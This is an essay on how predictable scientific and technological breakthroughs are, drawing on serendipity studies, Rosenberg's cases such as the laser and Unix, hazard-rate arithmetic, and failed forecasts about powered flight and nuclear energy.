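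The accident is better documented for penicillin. In September 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, came back from holiday and found that mould had contaminated one of his dishes and the bacteria near it were dying. He had seen something similar a few years earlier, when a drop from his runny nose fell on a dish and dissolved some of the bacteria. That led him to discover lysozyme, an enzyme that breaks bacteria down. Yaqub thinks this experience made him alert to such effects.

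Fleming recognised what he had found but never managed to turn it into a medicine. Howard Florey and Ernst Chain took up penicillin at Oxford about ten years later, and American drug companies helped them mass-produce it. They also needed a better mould, and Yaqub credits a laboratory aide, Mary Hunt, with noticing one on a rotten cantaloupe in a fruit market. A forecaster in 1935 could have read Fleming's paper and asked chemists about the remaining question, which was whether anyone would purify the substance and produce enough of it.

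Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson found the cosmic background radiation in 1964, while preparing an antenna at Bell Laboratories in New Jersey for radio astronomy. The antenna picked up a faint hiss from every direction. They suspected the equipment, and even cleared out pigeons that had been nesting in the antenna. Yaqub considers the discovery serendipitous because Penzias and Wilson did not know that George Gamow and his colleagues had predicted such radiation in the 1940s.

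Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson understood the hiss in their radio antenna at Bell Labs only after contacting physicists at Princeton, less than an hour's drive away. The Princeton physicists had independently rederived an earlier prediction that radiation from the early universe should still be detectable, and were building a receiver to look for it. They detected the radiation within about a year. A forecaster who had talked to the Princeton group in 1964 could have judged the discovery likely within a few years.

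### How common serendipity is

Juan Miguel Campanario made the best-known count of serendipitous findings in 1996. He read 205 Citation Classics commentaries, short pieces in which scientists recalled how their papers, all among the 400 most cited, came about. Seventeen of the commentaries, or 8.3%, mentioned some kind of serendipity. He found that only five of the seventeen original papers explained the accident or gave enough hints to reconstruct it. McCay-Peet and Wells (2017) note that only 1–2% of the commentaries use the word "serendipity" itself.

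Bornmann (2014), in *Measuring impact in research evaluations*, treats this count as good evidence of serendipity and concludes that important progress in science is often unpredictable. The count is weak support for "often", as more than nine in ten commentaries mentioned no accident. The most cited papers are also a poor sample of breakthroughs, because many describe laboratory methods that thousands of people use. The true rate could be higher or lower than 8.3%, since scientists may leave accidents out to make their work look more purposeful, or put them in because they make a better story.

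Ross and colleagues quote higher rates from other studies. The rate was 17% in a 2016 survey of over 3,000 researchers. They also quote 33%, but from an article on anticancer drugs. Drug research is likely to have a high rate because doctors give the drugs to patients and notice effects that nobody was testing for.

Sampat and Yaqub proposed treating serendipity as "a hypothesis, not a fact" and testing it on the grants of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research. *Unexpectedness in medical research* (Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of such a test on 90,962 grants and about 1.25 million pairs of a grant and a resulting publication. The NIH labels each grant with categories such as diseases and research areas. The researchers trained a program on the grants' summaries and labels, then used it to label the publications.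 They called a category unexpected if the publication had it and the grant did not.

By this measure, 70% of the publications had at least one unexpected category. Some categories are nearly the same, such as "tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health", so the researchers also merged the categories into 32 clusters, which lowered the share to 58%. In 11% of cases, the publication shared no cluster with its grant. To check the program, two experts classified the diseases in 38 pairs by hand. They agreed with it on 18 of the 19 pairs it had marked as unexpected and on 15 of the 19 it had not.

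These figures show that medical research often strays from its stated subject, but this is much more common than serendipity. A cancer researcher who publishes a paper that also concerns diabetes may have planned to do so. Some of the unexpected categories are also mistakes by the program, whose labels overlapped with the NIH's by about 80% on grants that were new to it.

The study is more informative about an old argument over planning. In 1945 Vannevar Bush told the US government that medical progress often comes from "remote and unexpected sources", and officials have since used the idea to resist directing research at particular diseases. Aslan and colleagues found fewer unexpected categories in disease-oriented and clinical research, as Bush would have predicted. But grants that answered a targeted call for proposals led to slightly more unexpected categories than other grants did. The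 differences were small, and they do not suggest that giving researchers a target stops them from finding unexpected things.

None of these studies gives forecasters a usable base rate, meaning the share of accidents in a field that lead to something important, because nobody counts the accidents that lead nowhere. Ross and colleagues compare this to publication bias, since people tell serendipity stories only when they end well.

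### Whether someone else would have found it

Accidents may determine who makes a discovery, and when, more than whether anyone ever makes it. The background radiation, the microwave oven and X-rays all fit this pattern. The Princeton group would have found the radiation soon afterwards, General Electric had a prototype oven, and by 1895 many laboratories had the kind of electrical tube that Röntgen was using. Arthur Goodspeed in Philadelphia had accidentally made an X-ray photograph in 1890 without realising what it was. Penicillin is a less clear case. René Dubos in New York found antibacterial substances in 1939 by deliberately searching soil microbes, so doctors would probably have had some antibiotics in the 1940s without Fleming's dish, but they might have waited much longer for one as safe as penicillin.

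The chance of an accidental discovery depends heavily on how many people are in a position to make it. Suppose that each laboratory with the right equipment has a 1% chance per year of stumbling on a certain effect and following it up, independently of the others. With 200 such laboratories, the chance that at least one succeeds within a year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. With two laboratories it is about 2%, and the average wait is around 50 years. A forecaster can nearly ignore luck when there are 200 laboratories, but when there are only two, bad luck could delay the discovery beyond her lifetime.

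Sometimes many people see an effect and nobody follows it up. Pathologists had occasionally reported spiral bacteria in stomachs since the nineteenth century, but most specialists believed that bacteria could not live there. Around 1980 Robin Warren, an Australian pathologist, kept seeing them in samples from patients with inflamed stomachs. His colleague Barry Marshall tried for months to grow them. As Yaqub tells it, the laboratory threw out its dishes if nothing had grown after 48 hours. Then some stayed in the incubator for five days over an Easter weekend, and the bacteria appeared. This accident may have saved Marshall a few months or years, much less than the decades lost to the mistaken belief. The discovery changed the treatment of stomach ulcers.

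These cases are all successes, though, so they leave out the chances for discovery that everyone missed. For example, people know about Kellner's limp-eared rabbits only because Thomas went back to studying his own.

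## Uses that nobody foresaw

Nathan Rosenberg, a Stanford economist who studied the history of technology, thought that people regularly fail to see what a successful invention will lead to, even after its makers have shown that it works. He made this argument in *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, a paper for a 1996 conference of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. He was disagreeing with the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who thought that the main uncertainty about an invention is over once it works. In Schumpeter's account, entrepreneurs have to decide with very little information, but after one of them succeeds, imitators can simply follow.

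The uses of new inventions are hard to foresee partly because the inventions are usually crude at first. The early electronic computer ENIAC was more than 100 feet long and depended on 18,000 vacuum tubes, some of which were always likely to fail. People who saw little demand for machines like that were right, but they didn't foresee how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable computers would become.

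An invention's value can also depend on other inventions that do not exist yet. And people tend to judge a new technology as a substitute for, or an addition to, something they already have. In the 1830s and 1840s people thought of railways as feeders for canals, and Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent was titled "Improvements in Telegraphy".

Inventors make the same mistake, often because they began with a narrow problem. Howard Aiken, a computer pioneer at Harvard, built machines to solve equations. In 1956 he said it would be the most amazing coincidence he had ever met if the same basic logic suited a machine for preparing department store bills. But the British catering company J. Lyons had been doing bakery accounts on a computer since 1951, so the remark, which Rosenberg uses to show how hard it is to foresee uses, mostly shows that Aiken was out of touch.

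Rosenberg thought "ignorance" was often a better word than "uncertainty", because decision-makers had no probabilities worth using. He admitted that his evidence was anecdotal. The economist Luc Soete, replying at the same conference, asked whether historians pick out the technologies whose effects were surprising. The records of three of Rosenberg's cases lend some support to Soete's worry.

### The laser, the transistor and radio

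Rosenberg reports that patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, at first refused to patent the laser because light waves had never mattered to communications. The story comes from Charles Townes, who designed the laser with Arthur Schawlow. The refusal cannot have lasted long, since the American Institute of Physics dates the patent application to August 1958, nearly two years before anyone had a working laser.

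The researchers at Bell Labs never shared the lawyers' view. Three of them, Nelson, Collins and Kaiser, recall in *Bell Labs and the ruby laser* (2010) that the laboratory wanted a laser from the start because a light beam could carry far more messages than existing channels. In October 1960 they told the press that they had sent laser pulses 25 miles across New Jersey. Theodore Maiman of Hughes Research Laboratories, who built the first laser, had named five areas of use that July, including extra communications channels and concentrated light for industry, chemistry and medicine (Hecht, *Laser Evolution*, 2009).

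Experts foresaw the laser's biggest use, telecommunications, almost at once, but they could not tell when it would become practical. Fog or a hill stops a beam in the open air, so telephone companies needed glass fibres that could carry light over long distances, which the fibres of the early 1960s could not do. Townes, in *The first laser*, recalls that people called the laser "a solution looking for a problem". AT&T began field trials of optical fibre in the mid-1970s. The first fibre cable across the Atlantic, in 1988, could carry 40,000 conversations at once, compared with 138 for the best cable of 1966. Rosenberg notes that even in 1981, an excellent book on the telecommunications industry did not discuss optical fibre.

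Bell Labs physicists first tested the transistor in December 1947, and the company announced it on 30 June 1948, according to Linda Hall Library's *The Transistor* (2022). The New York Times ran the news on page 46, and its first sentence, which the IT History Society quotes, was about radio. Rosenberg mistakenly says that Bell Labs made the transistor public in December 1947 and that the newspaper suggested only that it might improve hearing aids. Hearing aids would still have been a good guess, since a hearing aid became the first consumer product with transistors, in 1952.

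He was right that people saw the transistor as a substitute. Bell demonstrated a radio with transistors in place of its tubes, and Time expected the first practical use to be amplifying telephone signals, which tubes already did. *Amazing Transistor* (1952), in Radio & Television News, still called it "highly improbable" that transistors would eventually replace tubes. Bell's technical staff were convinced the invention was important, but its largest effects came after engineers learned to put many transistors on one piece of silicon, which had no equivalent among tubes.

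Guglielmo Marconi, the inventor of radio, misjudged its market. He expected to serve navies, steamship companies and newspapers that wanted to send private messages where wires could not reach. Rosenberg contrasts him with David Sarnoff, later the head of the radio company RCA, who imagined music and news in every home. The evidence for Sarnoff's foresight is a memo proposing a "Radio Music Box", supposedly from 1916. According to the historical site earlyradiohistory.us, a short note from that year does mention a "music box scheme", but the detailed text may date from 1920.

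Sarnoff also had an example close by in New York, where he lived. Telephony's *Wireless Transmission of News* (1916) reported that the inventor Lee de Forest was sending out music and war bulletins every evening from a laboratory there. In London, Electrical Review's *New Possibilities in Radio Service* (1918) reported, the engineer A. A. Campbell Swinton said that sending information to everyone had always seemed to him the "proper field" of wireless telegraphy. He imagined a speaker addressing thousands of listeners across half the globe, but even he gave most of his attention to a wireless version of the news printers that London clubs already had.

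Some people foresaw radio broadcasting, but they were worse at predicting how big it would become and how it would be funded. In his memo, Sarnoff supposed that a million American families, about 7% of the total, might buy a radio, and that these sales would pay for the programmes. Far more families bought one, but RCA found that it could not fund broadcasting without advertising.

### Unix, a small project after a large one

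Unix is an operating system, the software that manages a computer's files and runs its other programs. Bell Labs researchers Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie began it in 1969. Ritchie's *The Evolution of the Unix Time-sharing System* (1980) is the fullest account by one of its makers.

Most computer users in the 1960s handed in a stack of punched cards and waited for the results. Time-sharing let many people use one machine at once from their own terminals. A system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) could serve 30 remote users, and in the mid-1960s MIT, General Electric and Bell Labs set out to build a successor, Multics, that would serve hundreds. Brown's oral history *Unix* describes how the project fell behind. A contractor failed to deliver the compiler, the program that turns programmers' code into machine instructions, and two Bell researchers, one of them Doug McIlroy,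 had to write a slow and limited replacement. Bell Labs withdrew in March 1969. McIlroy recalled a million dollars' worth of equipment in the attic with three people playing on it.

Thompson and Ritchie were among the last at Bell Labs working on Multics. It could not yet support many users, but the two of them could use it, and they did not want to go back to punched cards. They also wanted to keep working alongside other programmers, as they had on a shared system. Through 1969 they and their colleague Joseph Ossanna asked for a medium-sized computer, promising to write an operating system for it. Management never agreed, though it never quite refused. Their last proposal combined a purchase, a lease and a trade-in, and after it was rejected they heard a rumour that the vice-president for research had said Bell Labs "just doesn't do business this way". Ritchie later thought management had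 a point, because the group was asking for too much money for too few people with too vague a plan.

Meanwhile Thompson, Ritchie and Rudd Canaday worked mostly on blackboards to design a way of organising files. Thompson also started an operating system for the old Multics machine. He gave up after getting it to type a greeting, because the machine had only months left at the Labs.

Thompson had also written a game, Space Travel, in which the player steered a ship around the solar system and tried to land on planets and moons. On the laboratory's big computer, the display was jerky and each game cost about $75 in computing time. He found a little-used PDP-7, a small computer with an excellent display, and he and Ritchie rewrote the game for it. They refused to use any existing software, so they wrote even the basic arithmetic routines themselves.

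According to Ritchie, he and Thompson mainly learned how to program the PDP-7 from this game, although people sometimes say that Thompson invented Unix to play it. Thompson then used the machine to try out the file system they had already designed. To test it he needed a way to run programs, then tools to copy, edit and delete files, then a program to read the user's commands. By that stage he had a small operating system. In 1970 Brian Kernighan, another colleague, suggested the name Unix as a pun on Multics.

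The PDP-7 belonged to someone else and was already obsolete. Early in 1970 the group asked for a new PDP-11, at about $65,000, roughly a tenth of what they had wanted before. This time they promised a system for editing and formatting text, which was Ossanna's interest, and said little about operating systems. Management disliked this proposal too at first, but another colleague, L. E. McMahon, found the money. The processor arrived at the end of the summer and its disk in December. For most of the time in between, the computer ran a program that listed the ways a knight can tour a six-by-eight chessboard.

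In 1971 the group kept its promise by offering the system to the Bell Labs patent department, which was considering a commercial product. Unix could print most of the mathematical symbols that patent applications needed. The researchers quickly added numbered lines, which the US Patent Office required and the commercial product could not produce. For six months, three typists worked on the machine that the researchers used for experiments, and any new program could crash it. The department adopted Unix anyway, and management bought the group a larger computer.

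The makers of Unix missed possibilities in their own work. McIlroy suggested letting users link programs in a chain, so that each program's output became the next one's input. His colleagues found the idea interesting but did nothing about it for some years, a delay that Ritchie called "a failure of imagination." They added the feature in 1972, after McIlroy kept insisting, and it became one of the most admired in Unix.

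### How Unix spread

In 1973 the group rewrote the core of Unix in C, a programming language Ritchie had created. Earlier versions were in assembly language, which is specific to one type of processor. A system written in C was much easier to understand, change and move to another computer, and Ritchie thought this explained much of Unix's success.

An old legal settlement also helped Unix spread outside Bell Labs. In 1956 AT&T had agreed with the US government not to sell products unrelated to telephones and telecommunications, in return for keeping its long-distance monopoly. After Thompson and Ritchie published a paper on Unix in 1974, other institutions asked for copies. AT&T could not sell Unix as a product, so it licensed the source code for a nominal fee (Toomey, 2011, *The Strange Birth and Long Life of Unix*). The settlement also prevented AT&T from supporting the software. Bell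 researchers showed a slide at conferences that gave the terms as "No advertising, no support, no bug fixes, payment in advance."

Unix users had the source code but no one to call for support, so they began to fix and improve the system themselves and formed groups to exchange the results. When AT&T's lawyers objected to Thompson sending out a collection of fixes, the president of one group got a phone call telling him to be at a certain spot near Bell Labs at 2 p.m., where he found a tape of the fixes.

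The University of California, Berkeley, developed its own version of Unix, from which Apple's Mac and iPhone systems descend. In 1992 an AT&T subsidiary sued the university and a software company over the code, which slowed work on a free version for ordinary PCs. Linus Torvalds, then a student in Helsinki, had begun writing Linux, a free system that worked like Unix. He has said that he probably would not have created it if the Berkeley-based version had been available. In 2011, Toomey listed Android phones, televisions, internet routers and some supercomputers among the machines running Linux. Since November 2017 it has run all 500 of the world's fastest supercomputers.

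### What a forecaster could have said in 1969

A well-informed forecaster at the start of 1969 would have expected time-sharing to spread. The US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, was paying for it, General Electric and IBM were working on it, and Dartmouth College had a system in use. She would probably have named Multics as the project that would shape later systems. That was a reasonable choice, because many of its ideas survived in Unix.

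A forecaster at the start of 1969 could not have named Unix, because nobody had started writing it. By the end of the year it was running on one borrowed computer with two terminals at Bell Labs, which wanted to do less work on operating systems. Even if the forecaster had known about it, she would have had little reason to pick it out from the other small systems that programmers were writing for their own use.

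Unix was less predictable than Sam Morgan, who directed computing research at Bell Labs, later made it sound. He said that if you order an operating system from a group of programmers, you get Multics, and if you leave them alone, things like Unix grow. But nobody has counted the systems that programmers wrote on their own and later abandoned, which would include Thompson's greeting message.

The eventual reach of Unix was even harder to foresee. Our forecaster could have read the 1956 settlement, but she would have had to guess that a ban on selling software would help Unix spread. She would also have had to foresee processors cheap enough for a phone and a lawsuit that held back a rival to Linux. She might have done better to predict only that, as small computers got cheaper, their owners would want an operating system that did not tie them to one manufacturer. Another system might well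 have met that need if Thompson had never found the PDP-7.

### The gap between an invention and its effects

A correct prediction in 1965 that Bell Labs would produce a new operating system in 1969 would not have shown when that system would matter. Unix itself was most popular in the early 1990s, and the first phone running Android, which uses the Unix-like Linux kernel, went on sale in 2008.

Electricity had a similar delay. Rosenberg dates the electric age from the dynamos of the early 1880s, but factory electrification did not noticeably raise productivity until the 1920s. Only 25% of American factories used electric power in 1910, and 75% did by 1930. Machines no longer had to stand where a steam engine could drive them, but owners had to redesign the whole factory to get the full benefit. Firms with usable old buildings were slow to replace them, so the early adopters were mostly new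 industries building their first plants.

A high price can delay adoption for years even when everyone agrees on the use, as it did with the microwave oven. Suppose a new device costs 100 times what ordinary buyers will pay. If the price falls by 20% a year, they will start buying it after about 21 years. If it falls by 40% a year, they will start after about nine. A forecaster who misjudges how fast the price will fall can therefore be wrong by more than a decade about when the device reaches the public, even if she knows exactly when it was invented.

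Rosenberg used the history of electricity to make a forecast of his own. In 1996 economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity. He replied that only about 25 years had passed since the microprocessor, that electricity had needed about 40, and that the great benefits might still be ahead. Soete distrusted the analogy, pointing out that computing was getting cheaper faster than electricity had, so it ought to spread faster.

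American productivity growth was already picking up, and it stayed high until about 2004. Rosenberg was right that large gains were coming, and Soete was right to doubt that they would take 40 years from the microprocessor. But the gains came about 50 years after ENIAC, so whether computers took less time than electricity to raise productivity depends on whether one counts from ENIAC or the microprocessor.

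## Missing steps that cannot be counted in advance

People misjudged what Unix and electricity would lead to even after both worked. Inventors also misjudge how far they are from making something work, even when they are close. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, offers an explanation in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He thinks that people who confidently say "fifty years" usually mean only that they don't see how to do the thing, which feels the same whether success is fifty years away or two.

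An engineer who is missing an idea, unlike one who is missing rivets, cannot tell how close she is to having it, and she may not know how many more ideas she will need after that.

### The arithmetic of a missing idea

Suppose that a goal needs one more idea, and that the chance of someone having it in the next year is always about 5%, however long people have been trying. This is a constant hazard rate, meaning the probability that an event happens in the next short period, given that it has not happened yet. The waiting time then follows what statisticians call an exponential distribution. The probability that the idea arrives within t years is

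P(T ≤ t) = 1 − e^(−t/m),

where m is the mean wait, here 20 years. Setting the probability to 10% gives t = −20 × ln 0.9, or about 2 years. Setting it to 90% gives t = 20 × ln 10, or about 46 years. So even a forecaster who knows the mean exactly has to allow a 10% chance that the idea comes within about two years and a 10% chance that it takes more than 46.

If ten years then pass without success, the expected wait is still 20 years. Researchers have the same reason to be pessimistic whether the idea will come next month or two generations from now.

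The spread changes if several ideas are missing, or if the forecaster does not know how hard they are:

| What is missing | 10% chance it takes less than | Median | 10% chance it takes more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| One idea, mean wait 20 years | 2 years | 14 years | 46 years |
| Four ideas, one after another, mean wait 5 years each | 9 years | 18 years | 33 years |
| One idea, mean wait 5, 20 or 80 years, all equally likely | 1.3 years | 12 years | 98 years |
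| Either one idea or five in a row, equally likely, mean wait 10 years each | 2 years | 24 years | 67 years |

A breakthrough's date is easier to forecast when it depends on four known steps than when it depends on one, because a long wait for one step and a short wait for another partly cancel out. A forecaster who can list the steps is therefore in a fairly good position. The range of likely dates widens again if the forecaster doesn't know how hard a step is or how many there are.

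Because she is uncertain about the mean, failure should also change her forecast. In the third row, she initially expects to wait 35 years. After 20 years without success, the chance that this is the hardest kind of problem has risen from a third to about two thirds, and she should expect to wait another 60 years. Her reasoning is correct, but it makes her more pessimistic the longer the problem goes unsolved, so if nothing else changes, she will be most pessimistic just before someone solves it.

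These figures assume that ideas arrive without warning and that effort stays constant. Real projects produce partial results, and the hazard rate rises when more people join or more money comes in.

### Powered flight

When Wilbur Wright accepted a gold medal from the Aéro-Club de France in November 1908, he said that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that men would not fly for 50 years. Two years later, the brothers were flying. As quoted in Aviation Quotations, he said the experience had shocked him so much that he had "refrained from all prediction" ever since.

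The remark came after a bad summer at Kill Devil Hills in North Carolina. The brothers' new glider was larger than the previous year's but produced much less lift than they had calculated. *Flying* adds that it had a problem with sideways control that they could not explain. Octave Chanute, an engineer who visited the camp, assured them that nobody had achieved better results. The brothers held the distance record for gliding but were close to giving up. Their longest glide was 389 feet, according to Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years*, which also quotes Wilbur's later recollection that they considered the experiments a failure.

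Experimenters of the time calculated lift as

L = k S V² C,

where S is the area of the wing, V the speed of the air and C a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. The brothers took C from tables by the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal. The constant k, named after the eighteenth-century engineer John Smeaton, had a generally accepted value of 0.005 (for pounds, square feet and miles per hour). The true value is about 0.0033, so anyone using the accepted one overestimated lift by about half. In August 1901 the Wrights suspected Lilienthal's tables and knew that Smeaton's constant might be wrong too, but they could not yet tell how much work it would take to put the figures right.

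Chanute invited Wilbur to address a society of engineers. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission credits this invitation with keeping the brothers in aeronautics, because preparing the speech made Wilbur go back over everything they had done. In a letter of 24 October, reproduced by Smithsonian Education, he told his father that they were measuring air pressure on curved surfaces in a wind tunnel, and that he was certain their table would be much more accurate than Lilienthal's. This work, already well under way about two months after Wilbur said "fifty years", removed one of the main obstacles. The brothers made their first powered flights on 17 December 1903, the longest covering 852 feet.

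Simon Newcomb, one of America's most famous astronomers, published his doubts about flight in a weekly magazine, the *Independent*, eight weeks before the first airplane flight. He gave a fuller version in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (Newcomb, 1906). He thought flight needed "a great discovery, not a great invention", and that inventors were therefore working on the wrong thing.

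His main argument was that flying machines become harder to keep in the air as they get larger. Making every part s times as long multiplies the weight by s³ but the wing area by only s², so the support per pound falls as 1/s. A machine small enough for a watch case might carry a button, but doubling its dimensions would make it eight times as heavy with only four times the wing area.

The rule is correct at a fixed speed, but lift also grows with the square of the speed. A machine twice as large can stay up by flying about 41% faster, if its engine is powerful enough for its weight. Newcomb had what he needed to work this out, since he explained in the same essay that a wing can bear any weight if it moves fast enough. He also accepted Alexander Graham Bell's point that the rule applies only to machines of the same design.

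He also worried about landing, because an aeroplane that stopped would fall as "a dead mass". By October 1903 the Wrights had landed gliders hundreds of times.

Newcomb wrote in the magazine that it was "quite likely" that the twentieth century would reveal natural forces that would carry people between continents faster than a bird, as Today in Science History quotes him. But he ruled out a practical long-distance machine made from known materials and driven by known forms of power. He suggested that success might need a substance a hundred times as strong as steel, or a way to reverse gravity. The Wrights used wood, cloth, wire and a petrol engine. Newcomb had expected the missing step to be a new law of nature, but it was mostly better measurements and a way to steer.

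### Nuclear energy

Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association in Leicester on 11 September 1933. According to an extract in Today in Science History, The Times reported him as saying that anyone who expected a source of power from the transformation of "these atoms" was "talking moonshine". He might have been referring only to the reactions physicists then knew. His biographer A. S. Eve printed a stronger version, in which Rutherford believed that people were not likely ever to control atomic energy to a commercially valuable extent.

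He was right about those reactions. Physicists split light atoms by firing protons at them. A proton that hit could release more energy than it carried, but nearly all of them missed, so the apparatus used far more energy than it produced. Europhysics News (2011) points out that a net gain of energy required a chain reaction.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin that spring, read about the speech in a London newspaper. In *Reminiscences*, a transcript of taped interviews, Szilard (1968) recalls realising, while crossing a street at Southampton Row, that a reaction could keep itself going in an element whose atoms split when they absorb one neutron and release two. Neutrons have no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel them as it repels protons. If every neutron released splits another atom, the number of splittings doubles at each step, reaching 2ⁿ after n steps.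 Eighty doublings give about 1.2 × 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. In practice, many neutrons escape or are absorbed without splitting an atom. The reaction keeps going only if each splitting causes at least one more on average.

Szilard now had the principle but did not know which element would work. He first suspected beryllium because the published atomic masses implied that its nucleus could release energy, but the mass given for helium was wrong. His 1934 patent application even mentioned uranium and thorium as elements that could release energy by breaking up. He considered testing all 92 elements one by one, but he found the task boring and meant to hire someone to do it. No physicist he spoke to was enthusiastic. Patrick Blackett, a physicist in London, told him he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas" in England.

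Late in 1938 Szilard finished experiments on indium, another candidate, and found that it did not work either. On 21 December he wrote to the British Admiralty, which was keeping his patent secret, to suggest withdrawing the patent because he could not make the process work. The next day the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann submitted a paper reporting barium among the products of uranium bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. Szilard heard the news in January and asked the Admiralty to ignore his letter.

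Szilard's letter is the best evidence in either case that people close to a goal cannot tell how close they are. It is dated, and he wrote it before he knew the outcome, after five years of hoping for the opposite of what it reported.

In early 1939, Szilard asked Isidor Rabi at Columbia University to tell his colleague Enrico Fermi that fission might release neutrons and lead to bombs. Fermi, who later built the first nuclear reactor, replied "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard asked what he meant, he said there was a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction. Rabi asked how remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi objected that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it.

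Szilard and Walter Zinn soon answered the question of the neutrons. On 3 March they looked for them, using radium that Szilard had rented with a borrowed $2,000, and saw them in a single afternoon. But there were other steps that nobody had listed. Fermi and Szilard thought their experiments showed that uranium and water would sustain a chain reaction, until George Placzek, a visiting physicist, explained why they were wrong. Szilard turned to graphite instead. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton pointed out that the reaction would produce a new element, later called plutonium, that might also undergo fission. Neither Szilard nor Fermi had thought of this.

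Getting funding was another missing step. According to Szilard, nobody in the United States experimented on chain reactions in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940, while the Columbia group waited for $6,000 from the government. Fermi's reactor first ran on 2 December 1942.

### Whether these were failed forecasts

Yudkowsky and the philosopher Toby Ord both use these episodes to argue against relying on experts' confident denials. Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, agrees with much of that conclusion but thinks the episodes support it less clearly than Yudkowsky and Ord suggest. Several readers disagreed with him in the comments.

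Aird notes that the evidence for Wilbur Wright's remark is a story he told seven years later. Aird suggests that Wright may have invented the story or embellished it in memory, or that he may have made the remark out of frustration without meaning it as a forecast. One commenter objected that these suggestions were speculation without evidence.

Other versions of the story don't give the figure of fifty years. Wilbur later recalled predicting that men would fly, but "not within our lifetime". Orville remembered him saying, on the journey home, that man would not fly within a thousand years. For men of 34 and 30, "fifty years" and "not within our lifetime" are similar forecasts, but a thousand years sounds like exasperation. The figure of fifty years therefore deserves little weight, but the accounts agree that Wilbur was deeply discouraged, so the story is good evidence that one of the two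 best-informed people in the world did not expect success soon.

Fermi's forecast may not have been a mistake. Aird points out that Fermi may have been well calibrated, and that this may have been the one time in ten when the unlikely outcome happened. Nobody can check without a larger and less biased sample of Fermi's predictions.

One reader agreed that the figure changed how he saw the episode. Another replied that listeners take "remote possibility" to mean much less than 10%, so a badly worded forecast misleads people as much as a wrong one. Aird answered that the difference still matters because asking for a number, as Rabi did, can fix bad wording but not bad judgment. The second reader also argued that a 10% estimate so soon before success shows how much information Fermi lacked. That is true, and it suggests that the chain reaction was hard to forecast, but not that Fermi forecast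 it badly.

Fermi was also estimating whether a chain reaction in uranium was physically possible, not when one would be achieved. He put the chance at 10%, before the first decisive experiment. Yudkowsky adds that he believes Fermi said in 1940 that net power from fission was fifty years away, if it was possible at all. That would be an error about timing, but Yudkowsky says he has lost the source.

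### Forecasts that change the outcome

Rutherford's forecast seems to have helped provoke its own refutation. According to The New York Review of Books, Szilard objected that even the great Rutherford could not know what someone else might invent. Aird thought the forecast's role in prompting the discovery made its failure less surprising, since the idea was not about to appear anyway. A commenter disagreed, arguing that Rutherford could hardly have expected his dismissal to inspire a discovery, so the connection shows how unpredictable discovery is. The commenter added that if confident denials regularly had this effect, experts would be most wrong about what they ruled out most firmly. Aird largely conceded the first point but doubted that forecasts provoke their own refutation often enough for the second to matter much.

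I think both of them made too much of the connection. Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission while studying what uranium turns into, not by following Szilard's idea. Once physicists knew about fission, Fermi thought of a chain reaction independently, and in March 1939 Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published evidence that fission releases neutrons. Physicists would have proved Rutherford wrong even if Szilard had never read the newspaper report. Szilard's five-year head start probably mattered more for politics, because it made him quick to see the danger, and in 1939 he drafted the letter that Einstein signed to warn President Roosevelt.

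Rutherford may also have been hiding what he thought. The historian John Jenkin has suggested that he may have been deliberately drawing attention away from a potential weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* reports that he feared the release of the atom's energy before the world's peoples had learned to live in peace. Ord replies that if he was hiding his view, the public still could not trust a leading authority's confident statement. Aird prefers the narrower lesson that people should be especially wary when an expert has a reason to play something down.

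Pessimistic forecasts can also be partly self-fulfilling. If they drive away half the people working on the missing idea in the first row of the table, the hazard rate might fall from 5% to 2.5% a year and the mean wait might rise from 20 years to 40. Blackett's answer to Szilard was a small example, since a search through the elements might have reached uranium years earlier.

Forecasters sometimes have to allow for the chance that a forecast will prompt someone to disprove it. Yudkowsky describes asking a panel of AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. Only two answered. Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, was present, and Yudkowsky remarks that if they had named anything too easy, Hassabis would have had DeepMind do it.

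### The best-informed group

Yudkowsky stresses that the date of a breakthrough depends on the people who know most about how to achieve it. Most forecasts come from people who know less. Suppose that 20 groups are working on a problem, and each would need 50 years on average to solve it alone. If their chances of success are independent and constant over time, the average wait until the first one succeeds is 2.5 years, even though each group could correctly estimate 50 years for itself. Real groups share ideas and blind spots, so the wait would usually be longer than 2.5 years, but the groups' individual estimates would still overstate it.

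Newcomb reasoned from the machines of Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, and the inventor Hiram Maxim, neither of whom had achieved controlled flight. The Wrights were much further along. They had accurate wing data and a glider they could steer, and they had applied for patents nine months before they flew (Kelly, 1955, *They Wouldn't Believe the Wrights Had Flown*). They were no longer as pessimistic as they had been in 1901, but a survey of eminent scientists in October 1903 would mostly have reached people who knew no more than Newcomb.

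Asking the best-informed people about powered flight would have helped in early 1903 but not in August 1901. Asking Szilard about the chain reaction in December 1938 would not have helped either, though he was as well placed as anyone to judge it. An outsider would also have had to work out whom to ask, and might have chosen Langley, who had government money and a national institution behind him, over the Wrights, who ran a bicycle shop.

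### Secrecy and disbelief

Outsiders cannot follow the last steps if the people taking them stop publishing. In February 1939 Szilard asked Joliot to keep any results about neutrons private, but Joliot published, and the Columbia group followed. A year later, after Fermi had measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons, his department head decided to withhold the figure, and secrecy tightened from then on. Harry Truman was not told about the bomb project while he was vice-president. Most people learned that nuclear weapons were possible when the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, more than two and a half years after Fermi's reactor first ran in Chicago.

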